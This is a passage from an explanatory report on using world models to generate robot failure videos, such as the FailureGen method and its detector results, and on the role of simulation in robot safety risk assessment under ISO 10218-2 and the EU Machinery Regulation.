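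They used a second network to read positions out of the world model, so they also checked that network's error. In a task with two rooms, changing only the starting point raised the error in the predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The second network's own error rose only from 1.1 to 1.7 pixels, so it cannot have caused the larger increase.

*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) starts from failures that have already happened on a physical robot. It takes the recorded motion from a failed attempt, such as one in which a two-armed robot dropped a reel of electronic parts, and inserts it into the recording of a successful one. A world model then generates a video of what might have followed. The videos are meant to train software that recognises failures, so FailureGen does not test a controller.

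The motion is real, but the world model predicts its consequences in the new scene, so the researchers label each video by what it shows rather than what they intended. Of 75 failure clips in the industrial task, 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one. People also checked the videos, and filtering removed about 10 per cent for faults such as visual errors or unclear outcomes.

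The final test used only real recordings. A detector trained with the extra clips recognised 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for the best detector trained on real data alone. It raised no false alarms in 41 successful runs, while the other detector raised five. The test was small, and the researchers corrected some labels and excluded some recordings after looking at false alarms, which may have made the results look better than they should. Even with a perfect detector, a generated clip would not be evidence that the robot would drop the reel in that scene. Getting that evidence requires placing the reel there and running the physical robot.

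### Simulation in safety approval

Safety rules for robots start from a risk assessment. ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot systems, requires one before a system goes into service, according to In Compliance Magazine's article on robot cells. The article describes the standard as it stood in 2020, and a revised edition appeared in 2025. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also requires manufacturers to assess their machines' risks.

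Engineers can use a simulated failure directly in such an assessment. If an adversary finds that a worker can reach a moving robot around the end of a fence, the engineers can move the fence while the workplace is still only a computer model. They do not first need to prove that the collision would happen exactly as simulated.

A simulation without failures supports much weaker conclusions about the physical robot than one with failures. The robot-cell article states that simulated testing cannot replace later testing and validation of the real system. An engineer who relies on a simulated stopping distance should therefore be ready to show a safety assessor measurements from the physical robot at the speeds, loads and brake temperatures the claim covers.
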